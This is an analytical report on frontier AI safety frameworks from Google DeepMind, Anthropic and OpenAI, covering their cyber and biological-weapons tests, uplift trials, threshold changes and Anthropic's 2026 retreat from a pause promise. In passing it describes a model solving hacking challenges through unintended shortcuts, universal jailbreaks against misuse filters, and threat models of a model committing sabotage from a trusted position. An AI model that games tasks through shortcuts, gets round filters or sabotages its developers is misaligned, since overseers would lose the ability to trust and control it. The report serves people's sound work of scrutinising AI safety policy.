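On biology tests, Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of laboratory questions and about as well on virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind based its case on what an attacker could do with the answers. Experts found that the model mostly saved time, and that its answers had too little detail or novelty to help low- or medium-resourced attackers cause severe harm. That is a reasonable basis for judging risk, but because the definition changed, the alerts alone can't show whether the danger had fallen. Google DeepMind kept the safeguards anyway. By February 2026 it was describing Gemini 3.1 Pro's information on these weapons as "highly accurate and actionable", whereas Gemini 3 Pro's had been only occasionally actionable. It still placed the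 newer model below the alert threshold because its instructions for critical stages were not novel or complete enough.

### The cyber alert and harder tests

The alert for cyberattacks lasted longer. It is based on hacking challenges in which a model must, for example, write code to exploit a known weakness. The twelve hardest are at the level of an experienced professional.

| Model and date of report | Cyber alert | Hard cyber challenges solved | Weapons alert | AI research test (human solution = 1) |
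|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Reached | 4 of 12 | Reached | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Reached | 11 of 12; 0 of 13 in a new set | Not reached under new definition | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Reached | No score given | Not reached | 1.27 |

Google DeepMind's November 2025 report said Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 challenges, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. Part of the rise may come from better elicitation, because the newer model had extra tools and could take more steps. Google DeepMind scored the results cautiously, counting a challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in 75 attempts. It also counted two challenges that the model had solved through unintended shortcuts, because experts thought it could probably have solved them properly.

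The company had expected these challenges to become too easy for its models and had prepared thirteen harder ones, each simulating a whole attack from reconnaissance onwards. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google DeepMind concluded from this evidence and a review by its cybersecurity experts that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level. It released the model with safeguards that block concrete help with attacks but allow defensive work and general questions.

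A score of zero out of thirteen leaves some room for doubt. If the thirteen were a random sample, a model able to solve a fifth of all such challenges would still fail every one about 5% of the time. More importantly, the critical level concerns how much a model helps human attackers, who can do some of the work themselves. Google DeepMind made this point in the Deep Think model card, where it said that an older set of tests for autonomous hacking could not rule out significant help to people. The same limitation applies to tests that require a model to complete a whole attack alone, because a model that fails each one at the last step could still save an attacker most of the effort.

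The critical level for cyberattacks had also changed. Until September 2025, it required a model to cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more compared with 2024 tools, which gave outsiders a specific figure to debate. Under the new definition, the model's help must add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind still uses its tests to judge how far a model lowers attackers' costs, but the Gemini 3 Pro report contains no estimate of the reduction.

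According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Google DeepMind ran additional cyber tests on the model because earlier Gemini models had already passed the alert threshold. Google DeepMind found it more capable at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but placed it below the critical level, and kept existing safeguards in place.

The cyber alert led to both safeguards and more testing, but these reports do not mention a delayed release or a halt to training. By the company's own assessment, the margin held for more than a year. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then its most generally capable models, had reached no tracked or critical level. A conservative threshold should produce an alert a year early, but a change of definition partway through that year weakens the evidence that this threshold was conservative.

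For its next generation of models, Google relied more on controlling who could use them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, separately assesses the tracked and critical levels for weapons and covers a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. Later that month, Google gave cyber defenders first access to another model, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026). Such a head start can let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The framework allows for narrower releases but doesn't prescribe one at any level.

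### Internal judgement

Google DeepMind decides where the alert thresholds lie, whether a model has reached them and what to do next. In version 3.1 it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, so that they don't needlessly hold back innovation. It may base alert thresholds on expert opinion as well as scores. For AI research, it may also consider how much its models speed up its own work, because it reasons that no outsider will put much more effort into that use than Google does.

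Google DeepMind's AI research results show how little outsiders can verify. The company uses RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks that take human engineers several hours, and scores models against a human-written solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, above the human solution. On one task it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google DeepMind reported that this was still below the alert threshold but did not give the threshold's value. It may well be right, since RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what researchers do, but outsiders cannot tell whether the next model needs a small or large improvement to trigger the alert. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that the company had run its safety tests but published only a quick summary.

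The GovAI commentary is most critical of version 3.1's governance section, a single short paragraph in which Google says it has allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures. The paragraph doesn't identify who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The framework also doesn't specify when outside experts must take part or what information they would receive. Google DeepMind used independent testers for Gemini 3 Pro, and they chose their own methods. But its own experts interpreted the findings, and Google approved the launch through what the report calls its "internal decision making processes".

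## Biological safeguards adopted without proof of danger, 2025

Before Google DeepMind did so, Anthropic and OpenAI had each added safeguards without proof that a model was dangerous, because they could not rule out that it would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than it knew the model needed, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent in July.

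The two companies set nearly the same threshold. Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's "High" level in biology is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats. Both companies concentrated their tests on biology, where they expected the worst consequences. But "significantly" and "meaningful" don't correspond to any test score, so each company had to decide which results would meet its threshold.

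### Claude Opus 4's mixed results

In the system card, or safety report, released with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. It concentrated on rule-out tests, in which a low score shows that a model is safely below the threshold. In rule-in tests, which are much harder and usually involve human participants, a high score shows that the model has crossed it.

In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's analysis had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 times, and the point of significant additional risk at five times.

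Opus 4 technically passed, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit of 2.8 to rule out danger. The figures support that judgment. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the Opus 4 group had averaged 70% or the internet group 22.5%, and Anthropic reported an uncertainty of 13 percentage points either way on both averages. The trial was also badly suited to proving danger. No model could have reached the five-times mark, because the internet group averaged 25% and even a perfect score would have been only four times as high.

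Other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First virology task | Below 50% rules danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Better than experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
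| Laboratory knowledge, four question sets | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Close to human level on three |

Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one virology task and between the two thresholds on the other. It did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. A test on troubleshooting virology experiments was no longer informative, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

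Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but could for Sonnet 4, the smaller model it released at the same time. The decision on Sonnet 4 took more judgement than the table suggests, because that model had also scored above the 50% rule-out line on both virology tasks. Anthropic relied on Sonnet 4's weaker results in the planning trial and on Deloitte's view that it was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, though the trial had used an early version that was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

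### Protections prepared in advance

The decision to protect Opus 4 came before these results. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold to need no extra safeguards, but had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to apply its ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before its policy required them and expected to need practice in running them.

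One set of protections addresses misuse. Separate AI models scan users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Slower checks look for anything these filters missed, outside researchers earn rewards for reporting weaknesses, and vetted organisations can get exemptions. The protections mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably defeat the safeguards, because a weapons project would need the model's help many times over a long period. Anthropic tried the filters and the reward scheme on Sonnet 3.7 before releasing Opus 4.

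The other set of safeguards protects the model's weights against theft. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls in its announcement, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy very large files unnoticed. Anthropic met its security standard partly by narrowing the standard that month so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

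### OpenAI's notice and ChatGPT agent

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach High. It said it would not "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. On 17 July, it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks on websites.

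A month is too short to build and test safeguards of this kind, but the forecast behind the public notice had given OpenAI much longer to prepare. The company had worked on biological safeguards for over a year and had already put early versions into models it considered below High, such as o3. Running them on real traffic let OpenAI improve its filters and fix problems in human review before a release depended on them.

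The evidence that ChatGPT agent had reached High was weaker than Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives results for a version trained not to refuse requests. That version did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, although all of them beat the average human expert. It set a new high score on correcting faulty laboratory protocols but scored below the median scientist's 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the agent about as capable as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that sort, while o3 averaged 1.5.

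OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the model. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgement. They expected complete beginners to still lack practical skills, and thought the model's errors could waste months of even a semi-experienced person's work. They worried most about resourceful, persistent novices.

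OpenAI based its decision on the accumulation of small gains. Its previous models had already been very close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several steps could together take a model past it even if each looked minor. This reasoning guards against a weakness in comparing each model only with the last one, since a series of seemingly harmless increases can use up the whole safety margin. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the release as High. OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote in a public post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

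OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's and included training to refuse dangerous requests, two layers of automated filters, human review and bans for abusive accounts. The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI fixed all seven before release.

OpenAI also gave one-hour quizzes on two biological agents to people without a biology background. With ChatGPT agent, average scores went from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. These participants used the version with safeguards, so the quizzes can't show whether the model lacked the ability to help or the safeguards kept it from doing so.

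### Costs to users and developers

Life science researchers bore much of the burden. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give the public detailed, practical help with biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, including some work on vaccines and treatments. The company planned a programme to give vetted institutions fuller answers.

The filters also made mistakes. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's second filter caught about 84% of the exchanges it should have blocked, and about 35% of those it flagged were false alarms. Ordinary conversations contain fewer borderline cases and far fewer dangerous ones, so these figures don't measure how often the filter affected ordinary users. OpenAI accepted these errors because it had tuned the system to catch as much as possible. Anthropic called wrongly blocked requests inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow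 range of traffic. It described the extra computation as "moderate" without giving a figure.

OpenAI and Anthropic prepared safeguards early to avoid delaying releases. In its June notice, OpenAI warned that if a model reached the High threshold, it could have to postpone the release, limit who could use the model or switch off features. Both companies had safeguards in place on launch day because they had built them beforehand. This meant doing the work earlier, and Anthropic did it without knowing whether its next model would need the safeguards.

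### Novices in a real laboratory

The tests before release mostly measured knowledge and planning. Building a biological weapon also takes laboratory skill, and evidence on that came later. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a pilot the company ran with eight people in 2024. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped, but all the participants did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many experts believed.

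*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run between June and August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group, of 76, could use the internet. The other, of 77, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks modelled on rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

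Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, although chance could plausibly explain that gap. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

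Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Even so, the upper end of the interval is below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its planning trial. The comparison is loose, because one ratio is for single laboratory tasks and the other is for a written plan, but it suggests that Opus 4 was probably below the threshold for the beginners Anthropic had in mind.

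The study by Hong and colleagues doesn't show what a more skilful user could have done. Participants had four hours of training with AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and the participants couldn't tell. But they also received a working laboratory and materials that an attacker would have had to find. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

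AI helps novices far more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Together, the two studies suggest that the companies' tests best covered the work where AI helps most, and so probably overstated the danger from beginners.

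The companies could not have known this in mid-2025, and most experts would have expected a worse result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity specialists and forecasters with strong track records. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, at 40%.

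### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

A company that says it cannot rule out that its model has crossed a threshold is much harder to contradict than one that says the model has or has not crossed it, and it never has to say what the model can do. In May 2025, Anthropic said it was still working out whether Opus 4 needed the protections and might remove them if it didn't. Four months later, it was still calling them precautionary.

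The public scores also do little to explain why the line was drawn where it was. In June, Ho and Berg (2025) questioned in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether developers' tests captured a model's potential to help amateurs build weapons. OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with human experts but did not say what score would have put it above or below the High threshold. OpenAI rated o3 below High, although the model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

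Once models improve so much that the quick tests can no longer rule out danger, every later model triggers the same precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in August 2025 by analogy with ChatGPT agent. The safeguards may well be right each time, but the trigger no longer distinguishes one model from the next, and governments don't learn when a suspected danger has become real.

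The main argument for acting anyway is that waiting for proof takes too long. One of the organisers of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Its results appeared about nine months after Opus 4. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grows 35x a year, which would mean a rise of about 14-fold in those nine months, far more than the sixfold buffer the company had once set. A developer that waited for the trial before building its filters would have learned that Opus 4 was probably safe, but would have had no filters ready for its successors.

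A small chance of danger can also justify safeguards. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the increase would amount to 400 expected deaths in one year, and even a one-in-ten chance that a model gave this much help would mean about 40. These are rough guesses from people who had just overestimated AI's usefulness, but they would have to be far too high before the harm of wrongly blocking some biology questions outweighed the expected deaths.

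The timing argument is weaker for misuse filters than for security. METR points out that a developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts if a later trial finds a problem, and that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. But a developer cannot recall stolen weights. This difference would justify putting security in place first and being more willing to relax the filters, but both companies presented the two as a package.

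Companies could answer the objection about vagueness without waiting for proof by keeping the precaution and stating in advance which result would lead them to strengthen or remove it. METR's article proposes laboratory trials about twice a year and suggests that companies decide beforehand what findings should trigger action. It gives 15 percentage points as an example of a gap between the groups that would change the assessment. Finding enough skilled staff is harder than paying for the trials. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a frontier developer, and adding another model to an existing trial costs much less than starting a new one.

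Outside experts have mostly supported the precaution itself. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity in February 2026 and later treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in both fields, a first for its Instant series. At this level, unnecessary safeguards use some computing power and annoy some customers. At OpenAI's Critical level, which also requires safeguards during development, the same uncertainty could stop work on a model.

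## Anthropic's 2026 retreat from an unconditional promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a promise that could have forced it to stop work on a model. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, and to pausing training or release if it couldn't. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards but no longer commits the company to stop if future models need stronger ones that aren't ready.

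The old promise was less strict than many readers thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund describe an escape clause in a footnote to the old policy. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version, it applied whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to act.

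### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections (ASL-3) or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
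| Help expert-backed teams make novel ones | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with Security Level 4 |
| Carry out sabotage from a trusted position, for instance inside an AI company | Describe the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk in regular reports | A strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
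| Pass the AI research threshold | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test models' behaviour, publish an externally reviewed report | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic mostly recommends results to achieve, but its own plans mostly describe work it will do. For example, it recommends that security at the AI research threshold roughly meet Security Level 4, which would protect a model's weights from theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic itself promises only research projects that might lead to that standard.

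Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will add more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It is hard to say how much protection the public lost, because Anthropic had never clearly defined the higher levels.

The change also removes part of the safety margin, because Anthropic had counted on a pause in training to give it time to install safeguards. Version 3.0 removes the pause without otherwise allowing for that time.

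Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026, and some of the revisions moved thresholds. Until May, a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold if it could significantly help a team build something far more damaging than the COVID-19 pandemic. Under version 3.4, the model must be able to replace one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Version 3.4 also counts weapons that are only as damaging as COVID-19, which lowers the threshold, but requiring the model to do the specialist's job rather than just help raises it. Anthropic also rewrote the AI research threshold twice.

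### Roadmaps and risk reports

Version 3.0 introduced two public documents. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). One goal is for Anthropic to become better at finding ways around Claude's filters than the hundreds of outsiders who can earn rewards for doing so. The goals aren't binding. Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't reach them.

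Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, explains the reasoning in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks public targets work when they are difficult but achievable. Anthropic's filters against biological misuse required work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes the work got done because everyone knew the company had promised the filters. The next level seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without a pause that might last years, so staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement didn't apply soon.

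Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic commits to saying when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model's contribution is small relative to that of other companies' models, and to explaining why the benefits justify continuing. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that does this in a structured way.

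They also note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic had removed information from the report that mattered to the risk assessment. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. In July, Anthropic narrowed internal access to the full reports, which had gone to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now receive them, and other cleared staff get a version with minimal redactions.

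### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' conduct determines what Anthropic must do.

**Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model past the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it led by three months and the safeguards took six to build, it could therefore resume halfway through the work.

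**Competitors with strong safety measures.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does. This duty does not apply if even one competitor is careless or reveals too little for Anthropic to judge.

If a competitor has adopted a significantly better measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything. Only this commitment applies to models below the AI research threshold.

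None of them requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, the case the rewrite was about. They also reverse the burden of proof. Uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 was enough to trigger safeguards, but here uncertainty about competitors is enough to release Anthropic from its duty to delay, and the company expects that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in.

Karnofsky accepts that these commitments do little, describing them as a signal of intentions and both their benefits and their drawbacks as "pretty low". He thinks a stricter rule, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were being careful, could force a very costly stop that nobody thought useful. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

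### Marginal risk and the board

Anthropic may still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little marginal risk. If it relies partly on this argument while judging the industry's overall risk to be high, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and Anthropic's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

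If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. The approval rule makes it harder for executives to use a rival's recklessness as an excuse. But someone must first decide whether marginal risk played a major role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Executives who conclude that the overall risk is low need no extra approval.

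The argument is also more convincing for misuse than for sabotage by a company's own model. Suppose two companies offer equally capable, unfiltered models that would help someone build a weapon. Withdrawing one changes almost nothing, because an attacker can use the other. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, although together they account for all the added danger. But running a model that might commit sabotage adds to the risk even if a rival is already running an unsafe one.

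### If one developer stops

Anthropic's case for dropping the promise has four steps:

1. The risk of a catastrophe depends on all leading developers, and one company controls only part of it.
2. If a careful developer pauses to install safeguards, others may carry on without them.
3. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
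4. A pause could therefore leave the world less safe, so a company shouldn't commit itself to one regardless of what others do.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

The first step is hard to dispute. For the second, Karnofsky argues that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, though he doesn't name them. He also predicts that no frontier company will unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of a policy like this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, gives a partial counterexample. OpenAI paused some training and testing that summer as a model approached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

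The third step holds only if a pause increases the risk from rivals by more than it removes. Suppose four companies each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from four points to three. The pause raises the total only if it leads the other three to add more than one extra point between them, perhaps because they hurry to take the absent company's customers or lose safety research they would have copied. Anthropic gives no estimate of these effects. They would more easily outweigh the benefit of pausing if the careful company added very little risk itself, but under the old policy it would have paused because its safeguards had fallen short.

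A pause might also help by alarming governments. Anthropic once hoped that evidence of a crossed threshold would persuade others to act. It now says the evidence is too ambiguous, since in biology it can't establish whether the risk is low or high. Karnofsky expects companies to remain in this "grey zone" for a long time. He thinks a company that paused there would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff, while a company that was still competing would be more credible when proposing that everyone slow down.

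He thinks a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he objects to promising one in advance, because the decision would depend on evidence and politics that nobody can yet specify. This is the best-supported part of his case, since Anthropic had already struggled to tell whether its models had crossed much simpler thresholds. However, it is an argument for a promise that leaves room for judgement, and the old policy's escape clause already did that.

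### If every developer reasons this way

If all four companies in the example accepted Anthropic's argument, none would pause, and the risk would stay at four points, although a joint pause would have removed it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that "cautious" and "incautious" describe what developers do, so a cautious company that races to keep up with an incautious one is no longer cautious.

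Karnofsky replies that the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which all parties would gain if they could trust one another to hold back, because he believes some rivals would rather win than see everyone stop. If he is right, a promise from Anthropic could never have brought about a general pause, but if he is wrong about enough of those rivals, the retreat made a pause harder to reach. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything like the Risk Reports. Four companies had weakened or dropped such pledges by mid-2026, but Google DeepMind began doing so in 2025, so Anthropic can't have caused all of these changes.

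The argument also implies that somebody outside the companies has to set the rules, and Anthropic says so in its policy. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation fall short of what its own reasoning requires. Karnofsky agrees that the matter can't be left to companies, but a critic on LessWrong complained that he said this in only one sentence, deep in a very long post. Another critic doubted that Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations would persuade anyone while the company wasn't bound by them.

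### Broken promises and distorted tests

Much of the anger was about trust. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of such policies, had argued that Anthropic's policy reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely if safeguards came too late. One LessWrong commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

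Karnofsky answers that a voluntary pause was never a central aim, and that the founders of the idea had always wanted escape clauses. The record partly supports him. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and suggested letting a developer continue if others were creating unacceptable risks. But the developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now considers that language too strong, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

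Karnofsky's account of the company's internal tests is harder to dismiss, because he had good access to the process and little reason to invent an embarrassing story. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required safeguards the company couldn't provide, and therefore a pause. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. His account supports removing the penalty for an unwelcome result, but it equally supports letting someone who wouldn't bear that penalty judge the models and safeguards.

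Williams and Freund were mostly negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They compare three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly and publish more. They prefer openness, partly because relying on the escape clause would tempt Anthropic to understate its marginal risk. Version 3.0 leaves that temptation in place because it allows the same argument, but Anthropic must now make the argument in a public report and get two extra approvals. They also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made alone without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing any model above a set level of ability.

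### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had made room for rivals' behaviour ten months earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer produces a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then make the adjustment only if

- doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
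- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim

Fortune (2025) reported that the change could let OpenAI release a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, and that experts were divided over the new framework.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's retreat because OpenAI's ordinary requirements stay in force until a rival's conduct triggers the exception, whereas Anthropic no longer promises the stronger safeguards at all. The clause is also stricter than Anthropic's old escape clause, since OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done, while the old clause covered developers that were merely on track to pass a threshold.

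The requirement to remain more protective than the rival gives limited assurance, because almost any safeguards would satisfy it if the rival had none. Several companies could also follow such a rule, each staying slightly ahead of the least careful, and all end up with weak protection. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but it tests only how much risk a company adds, so it is easier to pass the more danger others have already created. Rivals also influence OpenAI's decisions when the clause is not in use. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to that routine judgement.

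In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain considers the newer document weaker, partly because it omits the commitment to stop development at Critical.

### Who decides inside the companies

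These clauses all depend on somebody's judgement of a model, a safeguard or a rival. The three companies assign that judgement differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and changes thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or a designee decides | The company; its framework doesn't identify the decision-makers |
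| Judges whether a model has reached one | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group assesses; chief executive or a designee has the final say | Internal staff and reviewers |
| Can block a decision to proceed | Board or Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Safety and Security Committee | Not specified |

Anthropic's executives have wide freedom in applying the policy but need the board's approval to change it. The Trust has gained influence since version 3.0 and now receives regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards, but the board only has to consult it on amendments. Despite the need for board approval, Anthropic issued five versions of the policy in the first seven months of 2026.

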